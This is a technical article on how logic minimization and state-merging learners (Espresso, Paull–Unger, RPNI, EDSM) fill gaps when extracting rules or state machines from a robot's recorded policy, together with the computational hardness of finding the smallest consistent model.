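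An unvisited state is on neither list, so it is a don't-care. *Minimizing boolean expressions*, a tutorial on a Python module for Quine–McCluskey, describes the same convention, in which the user supplies any two of the three sets and the module infers the third. Hayes and Shah's original method most likely works this way too, since the baseline follows it closely. The delivery robot might then answer "When do you stop?" with "I stop when there is an obstacle", although it has never encountered an obstacle without a person nearby.

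The blanks can far outnumber the recorded states. In one search-and-rescue example, Boggess and colleagues describe each of three robots by six binary features, which makes 18 digits and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible combinations. Their recorded model has 63 states, about 0.02 percent of that. Many of the other 262,081 combinations probably can't happen, such as a robot being next to two distant tasks at once. But the minimizer isn't given that information, and it can fill in all of them in whatever way shortens the sentence.

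Boggess and colleagues call the recorded model sound because every transition in it matches at least one sampled decision. The sentences don't have this property, because a short sentence usually covers many combinations that nobody sampled, and its wording doesn't distinguish them from the sampled ones.

Their own version keeps only the robots and features that matter to the question. To explain when the aerial robot rescues the victim, it keeps two features for each of the three robots, which leaves 64 combinations. This filtering makes the sentences shorter and the minimization faster, but it relies on human knowledge of the task and could hide a policy's dependence on something that shouldn't matter. If the robots rescue the victim only when there is no fire, dropping the fire features can put the same row on both lists. OCTTOOLS treats such an overlap as an error, but Espresso may not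 detect it while minimizing.

Answering "why not" questions discards even more. For these, Boggess and colleagues use the state in the question as the only target, and the states where the agents did act as the non-targets. For the delivery robot, the question "Why don't you stop at 001?" has the target 001 and the non-targets 110 and 111. The recorded state 000 is neither, so it becomes a don't-care along with the four unvisited states. This leaves two equally short answers, "because there is no obstacle" and "because no person is near". Someone who hears the first will probably expect the robot to stop if they put a box in front of it.

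### "Must" and "may"

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include some uncertainty in the sentences that explain a policy. They study teams in which each agent acts on its own local observations, without a shared clock. For each recorded episode, they draw a diagram showing which tasks must have come before others. If agents 2 and 4 complete task C, and the diagram doesn't place task B before or after it, it is unclear whether B was a precondition for C.

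Their method marks B as uncertain and enters it as completed when preparing the rows for Quine–McCluskey. This also fills a gap with an assumed value, but the sentence template uses "must" for conditions with a known order and "may" for uncertain ones, as in a statement that task A must be completed and task B may need to be.

In a study with 21 participants, people using these explanations answered significantly more questions correctly than people using a baseline adapted from Hayes and Shah. This held for all three types of question, and they didn't take longer to answer. For the "why not" questions, participants saw an explanation of a failure on one map and predicted what would happen on another, which is a good test of whether an explanation gives people the right expectations. Part of the improvement may have come from information about how the agents cooperate, which the baseline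 lacks, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the word "may".

The wording can also become too vague to use. In a warehouse problem with 4 agents and 19 tasks, the explanations of when agents do something contained no certain features and 153 uncertain ones. The baseline explanations contained 267 features, all presented as certain.

In these explanations, "may" expresses only uncertainty about the order of events that occurred. A combination of features that never appeared in the recorded episodes is still on neither list, and the minimizer can decide whether the rule covers it without adding a "may". The same template could also mark conditions that depend on unvisited states, if the program checked for them.

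### Trees and decision diagrams

A decision tree assigns an action to every possible state, including unvisited ones, without using a don't-care set. It tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds an action. For the delivery robot, testing either o or p perfectly separates the recorded stops from the recorded goes, while testing l doesn't separate them at all. If a program grows the tree by picking the most informative test, the same tie as before arises between o and p, and the program may break it by taking whichever column comes first in the data file.

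If it picks o, the "stop" leaf covers four states, only two of which the robot has visited. Most programs print how many recorded examples reached each leaf, but that count doesn't show whether the robot visited every state the leaf covers. A leaf's 10,000 examples could all come from states 110 and 111.

A binary decision diagram is like a tree, but it tests the features in a fixed order and shares identical branches. Don't-cares let it skip tests. Suppose the order is o, p, l. When there is no obstacle, the diagram tests p next. One branch of that test leads to "go" and the other contains only blanks, so the diagram can treat the blanks as "go" and drop the test. It can do the same on the obstacle side, where both branches then lead to "stop". This leaves a single test on o, which gives the rule "stop if obstacle". If the order is p, o, l, the same simplification gives "stop if person".

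### How often the smallest rule is right

Choosing a small rule is still a sensible way to guess. *OPTDTALS* (2024) describes a method for designing approximate circuits with decision trees and tests it on functions from a 2020 circuit-design contest. On those functions, exact synthesis from the training examples produced very large circuits that overfitted, matching the examples but doing worse on new inputs.

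Ghoukasian and Kratsios measured how accurately Espresso predicts outputs when it treats every unobserved input as a don't-care. They generated random rules that depend on only some of the available features, gave Espresso part of each truth table, and scored the result on the whole table or a large random sample. Because the correct outputs were random, blind guessing would score about 50 percent. The shares below are calculated from their settings.

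| Features | Features that matter | Inputs observed | Share of table observed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 1,000 | 24% | 96.5% |
| 12 | 8 | 500 | 12% | 77.8% |
| 15 | 8 | 4,000 | 12% | 100% |
| 15 | 8 | 500 | 1.5% | 65.1% |
| 23 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.05% | 100% |
| 20 | 15 | 32,768 | 3.1% | 57.1% |

The share of the table that is filled is a poor guide to Espresso's accuracy on the rest. Espresso got everything right with one input in 2,000 observed, but did only slightly better than guessing with one in 32. The complexity of the true rule matters more. Eight features have 256 combinations, so 4,000 observations cover each combination about 16 times on average. Fifteen features have 32,768 combinations, so the same number of observations can cover at most about an eighth of them. Irrelevant features can also lower accuracy. With 1,000 observations and eight relevant features, accuracy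 fell from 96.5 percent to 83.9 percent when the total number of features rose from 12 to 15.

Rollouts would probably give worse results than these, because Ghoukasian and Kratsios drew their inputs uniformly at random, so no two features were correlated. For the delivery robot, an input drawn that way would have a 50 percent chance of being one of the four unvisited states. In the robot's actual recordings, obstacles and people always appear together, so another million steps of the same kind would leave the two minimal rules tied. A trained agent often produces correlations like this through its own behavior, for example by avoiding places where it would meet one feature without the other.

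### What to print beside a rule

A minimized rule is much safer to use if it comes with a few facts that the program already has. For the delivery robot, these facts would fit in a small table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Minimized rule | Stop if obstacle |
| States visited | 4 of 8 |
| Treatment of blanks | Don't-care |
| Visited states behind the rule | 2 of the 4 states it covers |
| Equally short rules | Stop if person |
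| Rule for recorded stops alone | Obstacle and person |
| Rule for recorded goes alone | No obstacle and no person |
| No recorded action | Exactly one of obstacle and person |

The two rules that cover only recorded actions are probably the most useful part. Each comes from minimizing one action separately, with every other state in the off-set. Neither rule can then cover a blank, so any state that neither rule covers has no recorded action. These rules are longer than the one minimized with don't-cares, sometimes much longer, because the blanks can't be used to simplify them.

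Anyone who can show that some of the blanks can't happen should remove those first and give the reason. For example, if the robot's obstacle sensor also detects people, then a person can't be near without registering as an obstacle, so 010 and 011 can't happen. Removing them reduces the 16 completions to 4. "Stop if obstacle" and "stop if person" still disagree at 100 and 101, so this doesn't settle the choice between them.

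With 18 features, a list of all the unvisited states would be too long to read, and there may be too many equally short rules to print. A program can instead count the visited states that each part of the rule covers and flag any part that covers very few. It can also rerun the minimizer with the features in a different order. If the rule changes, its original wording depended partly on the order, and any state where the two versions disagree is worth testing on the agent.

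## Merging states when transitions are missing

Policies with memory have the same problem, except that a blank is now a missing next state. A program shrinks a transition table by merging states that behave alike. The entries in a complete table determine which states those are, but a table with blanks may not contain enough information to tell. The program's choice of which states to merge is then a prediction about the agent.

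### Complete machines

Two states of a complete machine are equivalent if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. Equivalence is transitive, so if P is equivalent to Q and Q to R, then P is equivalent to R. The states therefore fall into separate groups, and each group becomes one state of the smallest machine.

Partition refinement finds the groups by first putting states with the same output together. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same input, and repeats this until nothing splits.

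For example, suppose someone fills the robot's three blanks by sending (B,x) to D, (C,y) to C and (D,x) to D. Sorting the states by action gives {A,B,C} and {D}. An obstacle takes A and B to D but leaves C where it is, so {A,B,C} splits into {A,B} and {C}. A clear path takes both A and B to B, so they stay together and the smallest machine has three states.

This is fast because every pass but the last creates at least one new group, so n states need at most n passes. Portland State University's *FSM (Finite State Machine) Optimization* reduces an eight-state example to five states in a few passes.

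The answer is also unique, and IIT Kharagpur's *FSM minimisation* has a short proof. If two different groupings were both correct, some pair of states would be together in one and apart in the other. States are kept apart only if some input sequence distinguishes them, so the grouping that puts them together must be wrong. Any two Moore machines with the same behavior therefore shrink to the same machine, apart from the names of the states, as University of Washington's *CSE370, Lecture 22* notes. For a complete table, the choice of minimizing program doesn't affect the result.

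### Compatible states

When a table has blanks, many input sequences reach one, so equivalence is impossible to check. The usual substitute is compatibility. Two states are compatible if every input sequence the table can follow from both gives the same outputs wherever both outputs are specified.

In the robot's table, A and B are compatible because both have the action "go", a clear path takes both to B, and B has no entry for an obstacle. B and C are also compatible because each has a blank where the other has an entry. But A and C are incompatible because an obstacle makes the robot stop in A but not in C.

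So compatibility isn't transitive. In the same way, a questionnaire with one blank answer is consistent with a copy that has "yes" there and with a copy that has "no", but those two copies contradict each other.

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) calls two states *apart* if a recorded sequence separates them, and calls that sequence a witness. For A and C, the witness is a single obstacle. If the recordings are accurate, apart states are different states of the policy. Compatible states have no known witness, but they may also be different.

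The same paper proves that if a sequence separates two states, any third state with entries for that whole sequence must be apart from at least one of them. In the robot example, an obstacle separates A from C, so seeing the robot meet one obstacle in B would separate B from A or from C, whatever the robot did.

### The Paull–Unger method

In 1959, Marvin Paull and Stephen Unger published the standard method for minimizing state tables with blank entries. *A Computer Program for Simplifying Incompletely Specified Sequential Machines* (Ebersole and Lecoq, 1968) reports that engineers used the method in designing support equipment for a Mariner spacecraft's computer. Ebersole and Lecoq programmed it at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory because doing it by hand was tedious and led to mistakes.

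The method first crosses out every pair of states with different outputs. For the robot, this removes every pair that contains D. For each remaining pair and each input, the method then lists the two next states. The pair can merge only if those next states can merge too.

| Pair | Next states after x | Next states after y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | D, *blank* | B, B | Compatible |
| A, C | D, C | B, *blank* | Incompatible, because D and C are |
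| B, C | *blank*, C | B, *blank* | Compatible |

Crossing out a pair can rule out others that lead to it, so the program repeats this step until nothing changes. For the robot, one round is enough. In a six-state example from Ebersole and Lecoq, five of the 15 pairs conflict at the start and ten do by the end.

The next step is to list the maximal compatibles, which are groups of mutually compatible states that no other state can join. The robot has three: {A,B}, {B,C} and {D}. A machine with one state per maximal compatible always works, so the smallest machine has at most three states. It has exactly three, because A, C and D are all incompatible with one another and so each needs a separate state.

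The program then has to choose groups that form a cover, meaning that every state belongs to at least one chosen group. The chosen groups must also be closed, meaning that for each group and each input, the recorded next states all lie within a single chosen group. *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (2021) proves that finding the smallest machine amounts to finding the smallest closed cover.

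Closure often fails. In another of Ebersole and Lecoq's examples, the groups {1,2,3,4} and {5,6} cover all six states, but one input leads from the larger group to states 3 and 6, and neither group contains both. They use {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} instead, and point out that other three-state machines are possible. Their program left the choice of groups to the user, who typed in groups to try. Choosing them is the difficult step, since the problem is NP-complete.

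For the robot, {A,B}, {C}, {D} is a closed cover, and so is {A}, {B,C}, {D}. Reading the transitions from each gives two machines.

| Machine | State (action) | Next after x (obstacle) | Next after y (clear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB machine | AB (go) | D | AB |
| | C (go) | C | *blank* |
| | D (stop) | *blank* | C |
| BC machine | A (go) | D | BC |
| | BC (go) | BC | BC |
| | D (stop) | *blank* | BC |

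Both machines reproduce the two rollouts exactly, but the robot behaves very differently in each. In the AB machine, it stops at the first obstacle it meets, however long it has been driving. In the BC machine, it stops only for an obstacle on its first step and drives through any it meets later.

Counting completions doesn't break the tie. Of the 64 completions, 32 shrink to three states, and the robot stops at (B,x) in 16 of those and drives on into the obstacle in the other 16. In the 32 that keep four states, it always hits the obstacle. Preferring smaller machines therefore eliminates two thirds of the completions in which the robot hits the obstacle and none of those in which it stops, without any new evidence about the robot.

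The merged tables also look better supported than they are. The original table had three blanks, while the AB machine has two and the BC machine has one. Merging A with B copied A's entry into the cell (B,x), but the new table does not mark the entry as copied.

### When one state joins two groups

A closed cover can put the same state into two groups, which never happens with equivalence. IIT Kharagpur's notes give a six-state example of a Mealy machine, whose output depends on both the input and the state. With the states renamed P to U, its smallest closed cover is {P,Q,R}, {R,S}, {T,U}, which has R in two groups. If each state could be in only one group, only R and T could merge, and the machine would have five states instead of three.

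The reduction to three states is possible because the table specifies no output for R on one of the inputs. On that input, the three-state machine outputs 0 from the merged state {P,Q,R} and 1 from {R,S}. R belongs to both, so its output depends on how the machine reached it.

A circuit designer can do this because the specification allows either output at any time. In a description of an existing policy, it is a mistake if R is a single memory code, as in the tables of Koul and colleagues. There, the same code and observation always have the same result, so one of the two outputs must be wrong.

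The robot's table has this problem too. The cover {A,B}, {B,C}, {D} is closed and has three groups. When a clear reading leads to B, the program can choose either group that contains B. Suppose it sends {A,B} to {B,C} and {B,C} back to {A,B}. When the robot then meets an obstacle, it drives on after one clear reading, stops after two, and drives on again after three. This machine also reproduces both rollouts, but it matches none of the 64 completions, because in the table the robot is in B after one clear reading and still in B after two.

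If the states are discrete memory codes, it is therefore safer to allow only separate groups, even if the resulting model is larger. Splitting a state could be correct if it is a cluster of memory vectors, because those vectors may behave differently.

This restriction also changes which pairs can merge. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) calls two states compatible only if some machine can represent both by the same state and each of the other states by a single state. By that definition, P and Q in the six-state example are incompatible even though no input sequence separates them, because merging them would require R to merge with both Q and S, whose outputs conflict.

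When a reduced machine allows more than one next state, a program can list the options. Ebersole and Lecoq's program printed all of them, which would also be a good feature for extraction software.

### Learning a machine from sequences

State-merging learners, such as Lexpop's Alergia, work from recorded sequences without the memory codes, so they have to find the states as well as merge them. They first arrange the sequences in a prefix tree. The robot's two rollouts produce a tree with six nodes, one for each distinct prefix.

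| Observations so far | Action | State in the robot's table |
|---|---|---|
| None | go | A |
| x | stop | D |
| x, y | go | C |
| x, y, x | go | C |
| y | go | B |
| y, y | go | B |

The tree is also a machine with blanks, but it has no loops. Oliveira and Edwards use this in *Limits of Exact Algorithms For Inference of Minimum Size Finite State Machines* to show that finding the smallest machine consistent with a set of sequences is the same problem as minimizing the tree. State-merging learners instead accept one merge at a time and don't go back to look for a smaller closed cover.

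RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference) is a well-known learner of this kind. *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages* (Soubki and Heinz, 2023) describes it with colored nodes. Red nodes will be states of the final machine, and blue nodes are considered next. RPNI takes the blue node closest to the start and tries to merge it with each red node. A merge can force later nodes to merge as well, because a state can have only one next state per input. If any of these merges would combine nodes with different outputs, RPNI rejects them all. A blue node that can't merge with any red node turns red.

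On the robot's tree, the start is red. Node x has a different action from the start, so it turns red too. RPNI next merges node y with the start, because both have the action "go" and no later nodes conflict. The node for x, y can't merge with the start, because an obstacle leads to different results from the two nodes, so it turns red and becomes the machine's version of C. The learned machine has three states and stops at an obstacle after a clear path.

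That prediction resulted from the order in which the algorithm considered the nodes. Node y could also have merged with C, but C wasn't red yet when the algorithm considered y.

The last node, for x, y, x, has no recorded future, so RPNI merges it with the first red node it tries, which is the start. The machine therefore predicts that the robot would stop if it met another obstacle. In the original table, the robot is in C at that point and drives past obstacles. The prediction contradicts this recorded cell because RPNI does not use the memory codes.

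RPNI implementations can also differ in the order in which they merge states, because the algorithm doesn't fully determine it (*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, 2025). They also differ in how they handle transitions that are still missing after merging. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (Giantamidis and Tripakis, 2016) adapts RPNI to Moore machines and replaces each of these missing transitions with a loop back to the same state. Under this rule, the robot would stay stopped if it observed an obstacle in D, a case no rollout shows.

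RPNI is still used to model physical systems that contain software. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) uses it to learn Moore machines from traces, and warns that merging states can add behavior that the traces don't contain.

### Merging by evidence

Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998), in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, call merges on sparse data "hopeful guesses". A bad guess harms later merges, because every merge restricts the ones after it. Price's solution, evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), makes the merges with the most support first. A merge scores one point for each output that it makes the program check against another and that matches.

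In a common version of EDSM, any blue node that can't merge turns red before merging starts. On the robot's tree, C is therefore available when the program reaches y. Merging y with the start compares three "go" actions and scores 2, while merging y with C compares two and scores 1. EDSM merges y with the start, so it also predicts that the robot stops.

This is very weak evidence. Five of the tree's six nodes have the action "go", so a match between two of them means little, and none of the matches involves what the robot does at an obstacle.

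Lang and colleagues calculate how many matches are enough under better conditions. In their competition problems, each comparison has roughly a 50 percent chance of exposing a bad merge. For a machine with 64 states, requiring ten matches per merge gives about 93 percent confidence that every merge is correct.

Many policies choose one action most of the time, which makes matches less informative. Suppose a robot chooses "go" on 95 percent of its steps and its only other action on the rest. Two unrelated steps then have the same action with probability 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905, so a comparison reveals a bad merge only about 9.5 percent of the time. About 70 matches would provide as much evidence as ten did in the competition, since 0.905⁷⁰ is about 2⁻¹⁰.

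### When the learner finds the true machine

Some merging learners are guaranteed to return the right machine when given a characteristic sample, which is a set of sequences with enough information to identify the machine that produced them. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) also requires that the learner still return the right machine when extra correct examples are added to the sample.

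Giantamidis and Tripakis define exactly what the sample must contain for Moore machines. For each state, it must contain the shortest input sequence that leads there, extended by each possible input in turn, so that it covers every transition. The sample must also separate the states, so whenever one of these shortest sequences and one of the extended sequences lead to different states, it must contain both, each followed by the shortest input sequence that tells those states apart.

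Suppose the robot's policy really is the BC machine, and that the robot stays stopped while an obstacle remains in front of it. Four sequences then form a characteristic sample:

- x, x
- x, y, x
- y, x, x
- y, y, x

The four runs total only 11 steps, but the actual rollouts contain just one of them (x, y, x). If the AB machine is right, the list is different, but it still has to include a run that begins with a clear path followed by an obstacle. The guarantee therefore requires this observation in either case, and the tie arose because it was missing.

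Visiting every transition isn't always enough to learn the correct machine. Giantamidis and Tripakis give an example with a four-state machine, in which five sequences cover all the transitions, but four of them end at an output that two states share. Only a further input would show which state the machine has reached. The learner sometimes picks the wrong one and returns a machine that gives wrong outputs on some longer sequences. Extending each of the four sequences by one step fixes this. A table of memory codes avoids this particular problem because the codes already identify the states.

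They also tested the guarantee on random machines with 50 states and 25 inputs. The characteristic samples averaged 1,305 sequences, and merging recovered every machine exactly. A simpler method, which kept the whole prefix tree and filled its gaps with loops, got only about 35 percent of individual outputs right on longer test sequences and never got an entire sequence right. How a program fills gaps therefore matters a great deal. But a machine of this size has 1,250 transitions, so the sample was about as large as the full table and left the learner almost no gaps to guess.

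Rollouts are unlikely to contain a characteristic sample. The proof that the learner eventually finds the right machine assumes that every possible input sequence appears at some point. But an agent's observations depend on its own actions, so some sequences may never appear however long it runs. Someone who only watches the agent can't supply the missing sequences, as a circuit designer could when testing a circuit.

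Soubki and Heinz found that learners can fail even with a huge amount of data if the right sequences are missing. They tested three learners on deciding whether a string belongs to a language, using 1,140 artificial languages. The original training strings all had at least 20 symbols. The researchers then added fewer than 1,000 shorter strings per language.

| Training strings | RPNI | EDSM | Alergia |
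|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 long | 58.9% | 60.7% | 56.0% |
| 100,000 long | 65.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 long plus short ones | 74.4% | 75.6% | 57.8% |

RPNI and EDSM performed better with fewer than 2,000 strings that included short ones than with 100,000 long strings. Soubki and Heinz conclude that the long strings probably lacked a characteristic sample. Alergia gained little from the short strings and depended more on the amount of data.

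Rollouts are helpful here because they record an action after every step, so each long run also includes all of its shorter prefixes. But if a trained agent always starts the same way, its runs repeat the same early prefixes. Starting it in more varied situations would probably help more than letting it run longer.

### Why small machines often predict well

Without a characteristic sample, the main argument for merging is that small models tend to predict well, and there is strong evidence that they do. In one set of problems, Lang and colleagues used target machines with about 512 states and trained EDSM on 60,000 labeled strings out of about 4.2 million. In a typical run, EDSM mislabeled about one new string in 2,300.

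On 1,000 smaller problems, two versions of EDSM had median accuracies of 80.9 and 93.4 percent. Running both and keeping the machine with fewer states raised the median to 95.5 percent, so the number of states helped identify the more accurate machine.

This works because there are relatively few small machines, so a bad one is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. There are 3⁶ × 2³ = 5,832 ways to build a three-state machine with two inputs and two actions. If one of these machines mispredicts the robot in more than 5 percent of episodes, the chance that it fits 230 independent episodes is below 0.95²³⁰, or about 1 in 130,000. The chance that any such machine among the 5,832 fits is therefore under 5 percent. With 20 states there are far more machines, and the same assurance takes about 2,700 episodes.

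This argument requires that episodes are independent and that future episodes come from the same source as the recorded ones, but the policy itself need not be small. The argument limits only the overall error. If obstacles follow a clear path in 1 percent of episodes, a machine could get every one of those episodes wrong and still be well within the limit. If this never happened in the recorded process, the AB and BC machines would both have zero error, and the argument would give no reason to prefer either.

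The competition met these requirements by design, since Lang and colleagues drew the target machines, the training strings and the test strings uniformly at random. Even so, when they cut the 60,000 strings to 32,500, typical accuracy fell to 50 percent, the level of chance. The learned machines still fit all their training strings, so a user could not have detected the failure from that fit.

Soubki and Heinz's tests were harder. On random test strings, the three learners averaged about 70 percent accuracy without the added short strings. On pairs of strings that differ by a single edit but have opposite labels, they averaged about 54 percent. For a robot, such a pair would be two runs identical except for one obstacle, and people often care most about those cases. A machine with the right number of states could also be wrong: in the few cases where RPNI's machine matched the true one in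 size, its accuracy averaged 94 percent.

Their benchmark also suggests that small machines and neural networks may not fill gaps in the same way. When both learned from 100,000 long strings, a two-layer recurrent network averaged 86.4 percent accuracy and EDSM averaged 65.5 percent, so they must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the test strings. The gap might be smaller with short strings included, and this wasn't an extraction experiment, since EDSM learned from the correct labels rather than the network's answers. But an extracted model has to predict what the network does, and the network may not have learned the simplest rule that fits the data.

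Which machine is simplest also depends on what we count. A University of Washington lecture shows two circuits that detect when a signal changes from 0 to 1. One has three states, and the other has four but needs simpler logic to compute its next state. For the robot, the AB and BC machines have the same number of states, and a program could break the tie by counting transitions or logic gates. It would then always return a single machine, but we still couldn't infer from that choice what the robot does when it meets an obstacle in B.

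## How hard it is to find the smallest consistent model

The robot's table has only four states, so we can check every grouping by hand and confirm that the smallest machine has three. We can't do this for larger tables. There are more than 10³⁷⁰ ways to divide the 383 states of one Pong machine into ten groups, and nobody knows a method that finds the smallest machine quickly for every table with blanks.

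For state machines, the difficulty comes from blanks in the table. When the table is complete, partition refinement finds the smallest machine quickly, and a version that John Hopcroft published in 1971 takes on the order of n log n steps for n states.

### What NP-complete means

Complexity theorists usually study yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a machine with at most m states that fits this table?" They call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length.

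A problem is in NP if a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. That is true here because it is easy to count a machine's states and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all, and P would equal NP. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, but the question is still open. Finding the smallest machine is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

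These results describe the worst case, so any particular table may still be easy.

### Tables and recordings

In 1973, Charles Pfleeger proved that minimizing a state table with blanks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a table and a number m, whether some machine with at most m states gives the same outputs as the table on every input sequence that the table defines. The machine may do anything on other sequences. Saarland University's paper *MeMin*, which describes a minimization program, uses the same definition. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm solves this problem for every table.

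Mark Gold proved a similar result in 1978 for recorded sequences without memory codes. The input is a number m and a list of strings, each labeled with an output. The question is whether any machine with at most m states gives every string its label.

Later writers often cite Gold's proof for automata that accept or reject strings. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) point out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* that Gold worked with Mealy machines, which sometimes need fewer states. For example, a Mealy machine needs one state to recognize strings that end in 0, while an accept-or-reject automaton needs two. The three researchers found counterexamples to two published adaptations of Gold's proof, one of them in a 2010 textbook, and gave a correct proof for strings over a two-symbol alphabet.

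Finding the smallest consistent Moore machine is NP-complete even when the data is a single run with an action recorded after every step, as in a rollout, and there are only two possible observations and two possible actions. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) prove this in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*.

If the sample includes a label for every string up to some length, an algorithm that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin published in 1973 finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time, but rollouts rarely meet this condition.

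### How the blanks encode a choice

Researchers prove that a problem is hard by translating a known hard problem into it. Dumitru and colleagues build on a 2020 proof by Zhang that translates graph coloring into a set of recordings. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Graph coloring is the problem of deciding whether K colors are enough to color the points so that no line joins two points of the same color.

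For example, a ring of five points needs three colors, because two would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of points.

We can turn this ring into a robot's recordings. The robot starts with the action "go", passes one of five numbered signs, and stops. It then observes one of five lamps, each of which belongs to a pair of neighboring signs. The recordings show its response to a lamp only when it has passed one of the two signs in that lamp's pair. It goes if it passed the lower-numbered sign and stays stopped if it passed the higher-numbered one. In the table, a dash marks a blank.

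| Sign passed | Lamp 12 | Lamp 23 | Lamp 34 | Lamp 45 | Lamp 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go | – | – | – | go |
| 2 | stop | go | – | – | – |
| 3 | – | stop | go | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | stop | go | – |
| 5 | – | – | – | stop | stop |

Signs 1 and 2 can't lead to the same state, because the robot responds differently to lamp 12 after each of them. The same is true of every pair of neighbors. Signs that aren't neighbors never have entries in the same column, so they can share a state. Grouping the signs into states is therefore the same task as coloring the ring so that neighbors get different colors, with one color for each state. The ring needs three colors, so the smallest machine has four states, the starting state and three stopped states.

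K colors are enough for a graph exactly when K + 1 states are enough for its recordings. A fast program for finding the smallest machine could therefore also solve graph coloring quickly.

The blanks leave a choice about how to group the signs. If all 15 had entries, signs that matched in every column would form the groups. With blanks, sign 1 can share a state with sign 3 or sign 4, but not both, because 3 and 4 conflict. Each choice restricts the others, and in a graph with hundreds of points there may be no quick way to find a combination that works.

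There are five ways to divide the signs into three groups, and each gives a machine with four states. In two of them, sign 1 shares a state with sign 3, so the robot goes if it sees lamp 34 after sign 1. In two others, sign 1 shares a state with sign 4, so the robot stays stopped. In the fifth, sign 1 has its own state and the cell remains blank.

None of these groupings puts a sign in two groups, so requiring that groups not overlap, which is safer for memory codes, doesn't make the problem easy either.

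For their result about a single run, Dumitru and colleagues encode the signs and lamps in binary and join all the recordings end to end. They insert a long stretch of 0s before each recording, which forces any small enough machine back to the same state.

### Getting close is also hard

The problem remains hard even if the model may be larger than necessary. Suppose the smallest automaton consistent with a set of labeled strings has k states. In 1993, Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved that, if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can always return a consistent automaton with at most kᶜ states, whatever the constant c. With c = 3, for example, that limit would allow 1,000 states where ten are enough.

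*Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) has a stronger result, stated in terms of the sample size n. No fast algorithm can guarantee an automaton within a factor of n¹⁻ᵋ of the smallest one's size, for any constant ε above zero. The prefix tree, which merges nothing, is already within a factor of about n, so no fast algorithm can guarantee much improvement over leaving the recordings unmerged.

Dumitru and colleagues show that Pitt and Warmuth's limit also applies to sets of full rollouts. They leave open whether it applies to a single rollout.

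If a fast merging program returns a model with 40 states, we know that 40 are enough to reproduce the recordings, but not whether that many are necessary. The program may have merged the wrong states early on and ended up with a larger model than it needed.

### Rules and circuits

Finding the smallest action rule is a similar problem. The input is a truth table with an on-set, an off-set and a don't-care set, and the question is whether a rule with at most k terms joined by "or" fits it. Bernasconi, Ciriani and colleagues (2018), in *Compact DSOP and partial DSOP Forms*, credit earlier researchers with proving this problem NP-complete. They adapt the proof to rules in which exactly one term must cover each state in the on-set.

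The result measures time against the length of the whole table, which doubles with each extra feature. By that measure, listing the implicants is fast. A table with 18 features has 262,144 rows and at most 3¹⁸ (about 387 million) possible terms, few enough for a computer to go through. The hard step is choosing the fewest terms that together cover the on-set.

Bernasconi and colleagues use the don't-cares to encode a matching problem. Suppose an airline has equal numbers of pilots, engineers and medics, and wants to put each person in exactly one crew, chosen from a list of permitted crews with one member from each group. The encoding gives each person a row in the on-set and each permitted crew a term that covers its three members. That term also covers many other rows, which is allowed because they are don't-cares. The remaining rows are in the off-set, which prevents any term from covering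 people who don't all belong to the same permitted crew. With n people, a rule with n/3 terms exists exactly when the airline can form its crews.

Finding the smallest set of rules is harder than finding the smallest state machine in one respect. William Masek showed in the late 1970s that finding the smallest sum of products is NP-complete even for a complete truth table, so filling in the missing entries doesn't make the problem easy.

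A circuit can reuse intermediate results, so it can be much smaller than a sum of products. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a circuit of a given size fits a truth table with blanks. His reduction is randomized, so a fast algorithm for this problem would give fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP. The proof depends on the blanks, so it doesn't apply to complete tables.

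### Runs that never end

Some requirements are about behavior that continues indefinitely, such as "the robot keeps returning to its charger". Automata that read infinite sequences can express them. *On Minimization and Learning of Deterministic ω-Automata* (Löding and Stachon, 2022) studies how to simplify these automata when some of the infinite sequences are don't-cares.

The most basic kind, a Büchi automaton, accepts a sequence if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Minimizing deterministic Büchi automata is NP-hard even without don't-cares, and the smallest one may not be unique. Weak Büchi automata are an exception, because they have a unique smallest form that a fast algorithm can find. In a weak automaton, states that can all reach one another are either all accepting or all rejecting.

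They keep this advantage with one special type of don't-care set, in which the beginning of a sequence never affects whether the sequence is a don't-care. An example is the set of all sequences in which obstacles appear infinitely often. For finite sequences, the only sets of this type are the empty set and the set of all sequences.

Löding and Stachon asked whether the advantage extends to parity automata, which give each state a number and accept a run if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. They considered only parity automata in which no two states have the same possible continuations. Even with this restriction and don't-care sets of the special type, there can be several smallest automata, and finding one is NP-hard.

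They also found that a polynomial-time algorithm can minimize how many different numbers the automaton uses if its states and transitions stay fixed. This works for any don't-care set that a parity automaton can describe. So simplification with don't-cares isn't always hard, and it can help to reduce something other than the number of states.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

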